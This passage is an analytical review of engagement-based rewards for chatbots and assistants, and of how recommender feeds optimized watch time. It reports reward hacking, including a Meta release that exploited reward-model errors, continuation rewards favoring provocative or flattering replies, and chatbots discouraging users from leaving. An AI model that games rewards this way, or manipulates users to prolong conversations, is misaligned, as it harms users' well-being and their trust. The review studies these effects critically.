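Confirmations should be penalized too. Walker cites earlier studies in which requiring callers to confirm every utterance made them less satisfied without necessarily helping them complete more tasks. Penalizing serious errors more heavily is better than removing the penalty for turns, because the agent can then save its questions for requests where a mistake would be serious.

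In tutoring, the conversation is part of what the student needs. If success means the student has the right answer, a tutor that supplies it immediately earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, while one that helps the student work it out over eight turns earns 12. If success means the student can solve a similar problem alone the next day, the ranking may reverse. With invented chances of 30% after being told and 80% after working it out, the expected rewards are 6 − 1 = 5 and 16 − 8 = 8. Walker describes a related assumption in a planned experiment by Biermann and Long, whose programming tutor would have used students' response time in its reward. They assumed that a slow response meant a heavy mental load, which teaching should minimize, but a student may also be slow because they are thinking.

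A fixed penalty per turn also ignores that some turns matter much more than others. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that scores for whole conversations dilute the few turns that decide whether the user is satisfied. One alternative is to rate each exchange separately. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a study in which callers rated each exchange on a five-point scale using a number pad, and others in which experts gave the ratings. Such ratings could distinguish a useful confirmation from a tedious one, but collecting them requires interrupting the user or paying annotators.

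### Calls to a library

Conversations between people are a useful test of the idea that satisfaction depends on success and cost, because speech recognition errors don't dominate them. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) examined phone calls to a New York library that lends braille and recorded books. A request counted as successful if the librarian identified a specific book that the caller wanted. Two annotators listened to each call and estimated the caller's satisfaction.

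The call with the lowest success rate, 62.5%, had the highest satisfaction score in the corpus, 4.7 out of 5. The caller made many requests, some for particular books and some for anything by a given author. Passonneau and colleagues argue that a vague request can lead the caller and librarian to work out together which book would suit, and that the extra effort can be worth it.

Their regressions don't show clearly what drives satisfaction. They began with 50 measures and kept 15, none of them a plain count of turns. In the 50 calls used to build the model, a higher success rate predicted higher satisfaction (weight 0.36, *p* = 0.012). When they fitted the same 15 measures to 26 other calls, the weight for success rate was −0.04 and far from significant. The number of segments that a call spent on book requests also lost significance, as its weight went from −0.15 to 0.03.

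The model explained 79% of the variation in satisfaction in those 26 calls, but 15 random measures would explain about 60% on average. The number of vague requests had a significant negative weight in the model, which doesn't fit the argument that such requests make for satisfying calls.

Success may have predicted satisfaction poorly partly because neither varied much. More than 90% of requests succeeded, and all the satisfaction scores were between 3.8 and 4.7. The scores also reflected the annotators' impressions rather than the callers'. The study is better evidence that PARADISE weights are unstable in small samples than that success and cost don't matter to callers.

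### PARADISE and a language-model assistant

Assistants built on language models rarely mishear users, but researchers can still use PARADISE to estimate how the number of turns affects user satisfaction. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) recruited 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The programmers judged whether iTrust, a health-records program, met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the American law on the privacy and security of health information. These were non-functional requirements ("NFRs"), which concern properties of a whole system, such as protecting the integrity of patient data, and are hard to check with a simple test. Two experts established the correct answers. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 34 conversations remained, averaging about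 12 turns.

They fitted the satisfaction function to 32 of these, starting from 21 candidate predictors. Before fitting, they removed one of each pair of predictors that were strongly correlated. The number of turns went at this stage, because it had a correlation of 0.981 with the number of turns that provided information. The final function was

*N*(satisfaction) = −0.583 × *N*(mean words per reply) − 0.485 × *N*(information-giving turns) + 0.422 × *N*(proactive turns).

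Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that dumping information on users makes them less satisfied, while taking the initiative helps. But 370 of the 406 turns were information-giving, so we can't tell from the data whether users disliked the information or the length of the conversations. An extra information-giving turn went with a modest drop of about a quarter of a point on a survey where scores ranged from 20 to 37. Replies that were about 100 words longer on average went with a drop of about two points. An assistant penalized only for turns could use fewer of them by writing longer replies, which these users also disliked. Some current training methods therefore penalize tokens or effort as well.

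None of these weights establishes a cause. Difficult requirements may have produced both long conversations and dissatisfied users, and with so many candidate predictors and only 32 conversations, some could have stayed in the model by chance. The small sample also makes it hard to interpret the absence of task success from the final model, which the researchers eliminated last (*p* = 0.134).

The participants' own judgments are better evidence that satisfaction didn't depend much on accuracy. They agreed with the assistant's assessments 91 to 94% of the time, yet its verdicts on whether iTrust met the requirements scored only 0.381 against the experts' answers on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. For one requirement about procedures for creating passwords, the assistant pointed to code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues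 warn developers not to train an assistant on their satisfaction function, because doing so would make wrong answers more convincing rather than less common.

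## Conversation length as a reward in social chatbots

Someone who talks to a social chatbot has no task to complete, so there is no successful result to reward and no obvious reason to hurry. If people talk for pleasure, a longer conversation seems to give them more of it. Developers first used conversation length to compare chatbots, and later to train them.

### XiaoIce and the Alexa Prize

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion for users to form long-term emotional bonds with. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success by "conversation-turns per session" and reported an average of 23. They knew this number was easy to inflate. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a session, while a skill that books a ticket quickly will shorten it. They therefore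 averaged over one to six months, because few people go back to a chatbot that only gives bland replies. But the average covers only sessions that take place, so it can rise when bored users leave. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users.

XiaoIce's longest session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and included 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier description of the system, presents its long sessions as demonstrating its value in users' daily lives. Zhou and colleagues report the same record, but add that they limited sessions to 30 minutes to make users take breaks for their health.

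Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams, set a similar goal in 2017 of keeping a user in an engaging conversation for 20 minutes. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), the first winner averaged 10 minutes and 22 seconds in the finals, with a rating of 3.17 out of 5. Ordinary users stayed for much less time, with a median of 128 seconds for the following year's entries at the end of the semifinals, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018).

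By 2021 the grand prize also required an average rating of 4.0. *Athena 2.0* (2021) describes an entrant that scored topics by multiplying the number of utterances in a conversation by the user's rating. A 40-utterance conversation rated 2 therefore scores the same as a 20-utterance conversation rated 4, so length can make up for a poor rating.

### Chai's argument

Irvine and colleagues made the case for training on length in their 2023 study of Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The argument runs roughly as follows:

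1. Users who find a chatbot's replies captivating talk to it for longer.
2. Users who talk to a chatbot for longer are more likely to come back.
3. A developer who wants users to come back should therefore reward length.

Irvine and colleagues state the second premise more cautiously, saying that captivated users both talk for longer and come back more often. If so, captivation causes both, and a trick that prolongs a conversation without captivating users might not bring them back. Irvine and colleagues also assume that social chatbots should be optimized mainly to be engaging and entertaining.

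Conversation length was attractive mainly because it was easy to measure. In a blog post on the method, Chai Research, the company behind the app, calls day-30 retention its main measure and mean conversation length an approximation that is easier to measure. Length also provided far more training data than ratings did. At 70 million replies a day, the app recorded about 6 million conversation endings but only 700,000 star ratings.

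### Training on the ends of conversations

Irvine and colleagues labeled the last *K* replies of a session unengaging. An average Chai conversation had about 11 replies, so *K* = 2 would yield about nine positive labels and two negative ones. *K* = 2 worked better than *K* = 1, perhaps because a dull reply sometimes makes a user leave one message later. Larger values brought no further improvement.

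The chatbot was a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The team had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The reward models, which usually picked the best of four candidate replies, were much smaller, and most had 124 million parameters.

Irvine and colleagues compared this system with the same chatbot without a reward model, in A/B tests that usually lasted twelve hours. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether the conversation continued raised mean conversation length by 51%. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. Generating 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but made replies slower and more expensive. The largest increase in length they report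 is 70%. In a separate 30-day test, their best reward model raised retention by 30.3% in relative terms, so a retention rate of 10% would have become about 13%.

Selection left the chatbot itself unchanged, but in May 2023 Chai used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's replies less likely to end a session, according to the timeline on Chai Research's website. By November 2025, the stated goal of the company's research on larger models was to increase revenue and screen time. The company says both rose by 25% the next month, when it deployed those models.

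### The effect of a few percentage points

A small change in how often people reply can make conversations much longer. Suppose the user sends another message after every reply with the same probability *p*. There is always a first turn, a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on, so

expected length = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 / (1 − *p*).

If *p* is the chance that a user continues after each reply, raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average conversation from 10 turns to 20, because it halves the chance of leaving after each reply. Chai's average of 11 replies corresponds to a *p* of about 0.909, and making conversations 70% longer would only require raising it to about 0.947. Someone reading individual replies might not notice the change.

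Some people are much more likely to keep talking than others, which affects what a length reward encourages. Suppose nine users in ten have a 0.80 chance (*p*) of continuing after each turn and talk for 5 turns on average, while the tenth has a *p* of 0.98 and talks for 50. The average across all users is 9.5 turns. Raising *p* by 0.01 for the nine lifts that average to 9.7, while the same increase for the tenth lifts it to 14.5. A developer who chooses models by mean conversation length therefore gains most from longer conversations with the people who already find it hardest to stop.

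### Do captivated users talk longer?

Chai's star ratings allow a rough test of the first premise. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict ratings and used them to choose replies. Choosing replies likely to earn four stars, the top rating, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Choosing replies likely to earn at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies thus seems to prolong conversations more than choosing the replies users like best. The test is weak because 84% of all ratings were four stars, so the reward models had few examples of lower ratings.

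Reply speed also affected length. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter, although the replies were no less interesting.

The 2017 Alexa Prize provides a more direct comparison, because Amazon asked users how much they would like to speak with the chatbot again. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) found a correlation of 0.11 between this rating and conversation length. Longer conversations contained more turns with praise (a correlation of 0.67) and more with complaints (0.49), as one would expect when there are more turns overall. The ratings were noisy and fewer than half of the conversations had one, so the true relationship may be stronger.

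Shalyminov and colleagues trained a model to choose replies using only conversation length as the training signal. To test it, they paired replies that users had praised with replies drawn at random from other conversations. With 500,000 training examples, the model picked the praised reply 82.4% of the time, slightly less often than a model trained on ratings (84.7%). With up to a million examples, which were easy to collect because length needs no rating, it reached 87%. This is evidence that length contains some information about quality, but a random reply is easy to reject because it often doesn't fit the conversation. The researchers had also removed about the longest 5% of conversations before training, some of which were extremely long because users had kept repeating themselves.

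### Do users who talk longer come back?

Irvine and colleagues tested the second premise by giving new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, for 30 days. The first model predicted whether the user would write again, the second whether the user would accept the reply without requesting a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The changes are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

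| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation brought more people back, so the second premise has some support. However, the model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, and a model that barely lengthened them had twice that effect. The margins of error are about 4.5 points each, so the first and second rows can be distinguished but the second and third cannot. It is unclear why rewarding acceptance worked so well, because all three models reduced the rate of rejected replies by about the same amount, 8 to 9%.

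The study's abstract says that a gain in length of up to 70% "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%. But the reward model that raised retention by 30.3% made conversations only 16.8% longer. A developer who compared these three models by length, as an easy substitute for retention, would have chosen the one that retained users worst.

### Replies that provoke an answer

Chai's experiments measured what users did, but not what the selected replies were like. Pang and colleagues examined the replies themselves. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public social chatbot, and the messages that followed them. For each signal in these data, they trained a classifier to predict which replies would be followed by it, and used the classifier to choose among 20 candidate replies.

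One signal was whether the conversation continued. Others were based on the content of the next message, such as whether it had at least 20 words, or had at least five words and sounded joyful. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. A single reply apparently contained little information about how long the rest of the conversation would last.

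Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, looking for replies that were sensible, engaging and friendly. The preference column gives the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns give the share of replies that a language model judged to have each property. The model agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

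| How the reply was chosen | Preference | Seeks information | Off topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest probability under BlenderBot | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 20+ words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 5+ words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
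| Not negative, 5+ words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, 5+ words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, 5+ words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The continuation signal was the only one that didn't improve preference, and it produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke the user into answering once more. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability under BlenderBot didn't have this effect, so the cause was probably the signal rather than choosing among 20 candidates.

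Each rate is based on only 200 replies. The continuation signal raised the number of controversial replies from 34 to 49 and unfriendly replies from 18 to 25. If we treat the samples as independent, the first increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second could easily be chance. The drop from 34 controversial replies to 17 with the joy signal is more convincing. The preference score for the continuation signal is based on only about 100 comparisons, so a one-point difference is not a detectable change.

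The classifier's scores also suggest that it predicted poorly whether users would respond. Its average score was 0.957 for ordinary replies and 0.999 for the selected ones. If these were true probabilities, the formula above would give conversations of about 23 turns without selection and 1,000 with it. Selection evidently favored replies that the classifier overrated.

Pang and colleagues never gave their new systems to users, so we don't know whether the provocative replies would have prolonged real conversations. Irvine and colleagues prolonged real conversations but didn't check whether the replies had become more hostile. Together, the studies make it plausible that a length reward encourages provocation, but neither shows this happening in a deployed product. The effect may also depend on the audience, since a controversial remark that keeps one user arguing could make another leave.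 Pang and colleagues also point out that fewer controversial replies aren't always better, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta's CharacterFlywheel is the most detailed public account of engagement training in a large product. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025. They judged each release by the breadth and depth of users' engagement over a week. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active, so it roughly measures return visits. Depth is total activity divided by the number of active users. It depends on both how often these users chat and how long each chat lasts, so it isn't the same as conversation length.

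Depth can also change without any user chatting more or less. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each in a week, and a new version attracts 10 more who send 5 each. Depth falls from 20 to 17.5. Conversely, a version that drove away casual users would raise depth. The two measures therefore have to be read together.

The table compares each release with the version before it. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher, first on conversations with the public and then on internal test conversations.

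| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, public | Reward model, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

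Nie and colleagues summarize this as a positive effect for seven of the eight releases. Depth did rise for seven, though the increases for V8 and V9 were within the margin of error. Breadth rose significantly for five releases and fell slightly for V8, but that drop was also within the margin of error.

The results don't isolate the effect of rewarding continuation, because the main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Some of the gains also came from new features. Image generation, introduced in V9, raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9 gained in total.

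V12's reward model score rose, but engagement fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and decided to keep its preference for a new version below 65%, ideally near 60%. The evidence for this limit is weak, because V11 and V14 both exceeded it on public conversations and had the two largest gains in breadth. V12 was the only release to score far above 50% on public conversations but well below it on internal ones. That disagreement was a better warning, but one failure among eight releases is too little evidence for a reliable rule.

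### Why Meta kept continuation out of reinforcement learning

At first the continuation signal looked trustworthy. In a small study, predictions of whether the user would continue agreed closely with the annotators' preferences. But Nie and colleagues decided that reward models trained on user behavior were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the reward model favored wordy answers over questions.
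- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model favored flattery, as in OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score the type of conversation instead of the reply.
- The reward model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

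The first two biases concern thumbs-up reactions. A continuation signal would reverse the bias at the end of a conversation. The chatbot's polite goodbye is usually its last reply, so it gets a negative label, and training would discourage the chatbot from letting the user leave, which some companion apps already resist doing.

The other two biases could affect continuation directly. Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or after messages of romantic interest. Even if neither caused the extra length, a reward model trained on continuation in logs like these would score such replies higher.

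Nie and colleagues still use the signal to help rank candidate replies for training. Ranking can only select from replies that the existing models already write, whereas reinforcement learning could keep pushing the model toward whatever the reward model overrates.

### Engagement and well-being

Nie and colleagues describe Meta's characters as a service for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they didn't measure users' well-being. They did track other aspects of quality, some of which improved along with engagement. For example, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Engagement training therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot worse in every respect, but a character that follows its instructions perfectly can still be bad for the user.

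Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a similar service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the first survey were more likely to still be using it at the second, and by then they also used chatbots more for company. Those with higher engagement at the second survey reported lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the first. The association was small, and less in-person contact statistically explained most of it.

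Zhang and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they measured later engagement, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who were losing touch with friends may have turned to chatbots. Either way, high engagement did not mean that these users were doing well.

The makers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, have defended an engagement measure by arguing that it tracks benefit to users. According to *SAGE* (2026), they exclude versions of Ash's standing instructions that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then choose among the rest mainly by next-day retention. They prefer retention to a clinical questionnaire because servers record it automatically, whereas many users never complete surveys. They also cite an association between heavier use of Ash and greater improvement on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.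 This is better support than Chai or Meta has offered, because it includes a measure of users' health. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using the app, and the association doesn't show that choosing instructions for next-day retention will make users less depressed.

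## What recommender systems learned from optimizing watch time

Companies that run video sites and social media feeds optimized for engagement years before chatbot makers did. Their recommender systems choose which videos or posts each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or comment on. The record from company statements, leaked documents, experiments and court rulings is now longer for feeds than for assistants.

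### From clicks to watch time

In 2011, YouTube's recommender system was maximizing clicks. According to Business Insider, views surged, but people often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Cristos Goodrow, who was responsible for the system, later gave an example on YouTube's blog. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it shows the match, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The viewer then has to try several more videos before finding the match. Each click on a disappointing video counted as a success, like the extra searches in the Bing case.

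In March 2012 YouTube began choosing its suggested videos by watch time, and in October it did the same for search results. The target included whatever people watched after the suggested video, so it was closer to session length than to the length of a single view. YouTube warned creators that they might not benefit from shortening videos to get more people to finish them, or from lengthening videos to add watch time. Views fell by 20% immediately, while total viewing time rose. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, add that YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention.

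Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a later version of the system, which used neural networks to predict watch time. An impression is one showing of a video to one user, and the quantity of interest is

expected watch time per impression = *P*(click) × average minutes watched after a click.

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. One has a misleading thumbnail and gets 200 clicks, but its viewers leave after half a minute, so it averages 0.1 minutes of watch time per impression. The other has an accurate thumbnail and gets only 50 clicks, but its viewers stay for eight minutes, so it averages 0.4 minutes. The misleading video ranks first by clicks but second by watch time.

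The network learned these values through weighted logistic regression, which trains it to predict clicks, with each click weighted by the time the user spent watching (acolyer, 2016, summarizing the paper). The odds it learns are the total minutes watched divided by the number of people who didn't click, here 100/800 = 0.125 and 400/950 = 0.42. These are close to the true averages when clicks are rare.

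Watch time penalizes a misleading thumbnail only if viewers soon notice that the video isn't what they wanted. A video that promises a secret and reveals it in the last minute can still get a lot of watch time, just as an assistant can prolong a conversation with a hook.

### Valued watch time

In 2012, YouTube treated more watch time as a sign that viewers were happier with the videos they found. By 2021, Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote that "not all watchtime is equal". He gave the example of sometimes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and said he didn't want viewers to regret the time they spent.

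YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Not everyone answers, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings to predict how other viewers would have rated each video. It keeps some answers out of training to check the predictions. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys among the signals, alongside viewing behavior and likes.

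A predicted survey answer is also a proxy. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Much of this error may average out over many viewers, but it also lets ranking favor videos that the model overrates. The real answers can also be uninformative, because people rarely choose below four on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out by offering choices up to "absolutely outstanding".

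Viewers can be satisfied with a bad video, even when they report their satisfaction honestly and the system predicts it accurately. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube uses human evaluators to judge the quality of videos, trains a model on their judgments, and lets the model's scores override watch time and survey scores.

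### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", mainly comments and exchanges among friends and family, over posts that people viewed passively. The new target rewarded posts that made people write something, so it was closer to an assistant's continuation signal than to watch time.

Facebook kept some users on the earlier ranking for comparison, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from internal documents. The change increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Changes in other measures, such as whether the feed showed people who were important to the user, were small and either barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and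 a group that had gone without it for six months.

Comparing users who get a new ranking with users who don't cannot capture all of the ranking's effects. If publishers write angrier posts because these attract comments, users in both groups see them, and the difference between the groups stays small.

A comment can also express anger rather than friendship. In 2021 Facebook stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. Cunningham and colleagues consulted industry staff, some of whom had also found that engagement conflicted with quality most strongly in political and health content. The 2018 change can't be the only cause of this conflict, because misinformation already made up half of Facebook's most engaging posts about the 2016 American election.

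### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to show how a company that only wants to help its users can still make them worse off by raising engagement. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

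Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at a series of items such as videos. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. They assume the following:

- While still interested, the reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item, but gives up *W*, the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
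- With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
- The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects a visit to do more harm than good.

The reflective self remains interested for 1 / (1 − *q*) items on average. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p* / (1 − *p*) items, so for users who open the app,

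expected session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *p* × *W* / (1 − *p*).

More interest and more moreishness both lengthen the session, but more moreishness reduces the benefit. The table gives a made-up example with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
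| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Moreish to the limit | 0.80 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting, not moreish | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and its length doesn't show which. If the company can change only moreishness, meaning how strongly each item makes the user want another, then every A/B test on session length shows an improvement until the user's benefit reaches zero. Engagement is highest at exactly that point, and after one more increase the user quits "cold turkey".

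Content that is hard to put down can also be more enjoyable, so moreishness does not always make users worse off. Suppose that in the same example *v* rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.8*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the benefit grows from 5 to 6 and sessions get longer. Beyond that point the benefit falls while sessions keep getting longer, and the longest sessions, at 13.6 items, again give the user no net benefit.

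The model probably understates the harm to people who can't stop. It assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth and can always choose not to open the app, so on average they are never worse off than if they had stayed away. Someone with a compulsive habit may open it anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness doesn't capture every aspect of addiction, such as how past use changes later enjoyment. The model also can't show how common moreish content is, because finding that out requires asking real users about their feeds.

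### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about these tweets in random order. Twitter's ranking combined predictions of about ten actions, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

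The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and angrier (by 0.27), but also slightly happier (by 0.12).

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Engagement ranking departed from their stated preferences mainly in politics, where anger can draw a reaction from someone who would rather not have seen the tweet. Pang and colleagues' continuation signal similarly favored controversial chatbot replies that people didn't prefer.

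Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by these answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents hardly changed. Asking users what they want can therefore correct for impulse but still leave them with a one-sided feed. However, with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

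The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Over time, ranking also affects whom people follow and what authors write. It therefore influenced the chronological feed too, and its long-run effects could be larger than the measured ones.

### Effects on retention over months and years

Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, several of which had run long experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return. In published experiments from 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But the ordinary feeds also contained quality filters and many other adjustments,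 so the results reflect the effect of the whole ranking system, not of engagement predictions alone. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feeds showed 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram.

Quality signals are scores for the content itself, such as how likely it is to be clickbait. Giving them weight usually reduces engagement somewhat at first. Cunningham and colleagues report two cases in which this effect later reversed, and YouTube's move to watch time followed a similar pattern.

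| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality signals for some users | After one month, impressions were up by about 0.4% | After two years, users were less active |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than without the change |
| YouTube replaced clicks with watch time | Views fell by 20% at once | Retention rose in the long run |

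Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In the first two cases, a test of that length would probably have favored the version that was worse for the company itself in the long run. Meta's week-long tests of its chatbot characters could have the same weakness. A longer test gives disappointed users time to leave, but it still measures activity rather than benefit.

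The evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but some of their other surveys did not, and there is no clear public evidence. The evidence that such signals change what people see is stronger. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another Facebook test, a model trained on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicks on the X that hides a post, reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

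Well-being is much harder to influence. Most ranking changes shift broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change for everyone and a 10% change for a tenth of users produce the same average. For example, diet videos may harm someone with an eating disorder even if they are harmless to most viewers.

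### Court rulings and regulators in 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman's mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury decided the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Damages came to $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

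The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that penalty is weaker evidence about engagement. *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (New Mexico Courts, 2026) explains that the jury instructions focused on what Meta had represented to adolescents, not on harm to the state's population.

In August, the judge in the same case ruled that Facebook and Instagram are a public nuisance because they pursue engagement even where this harms teenagers, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund and to limit minors in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day. The order also restricts AI chatbots, as PBS (2026) reports, and Meta has said it will appeal. But the judge refused the state's request to make Meta redesign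 its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land (2026), so the ruling limits minors' time on the platforms without changing what the algorithms optimize.

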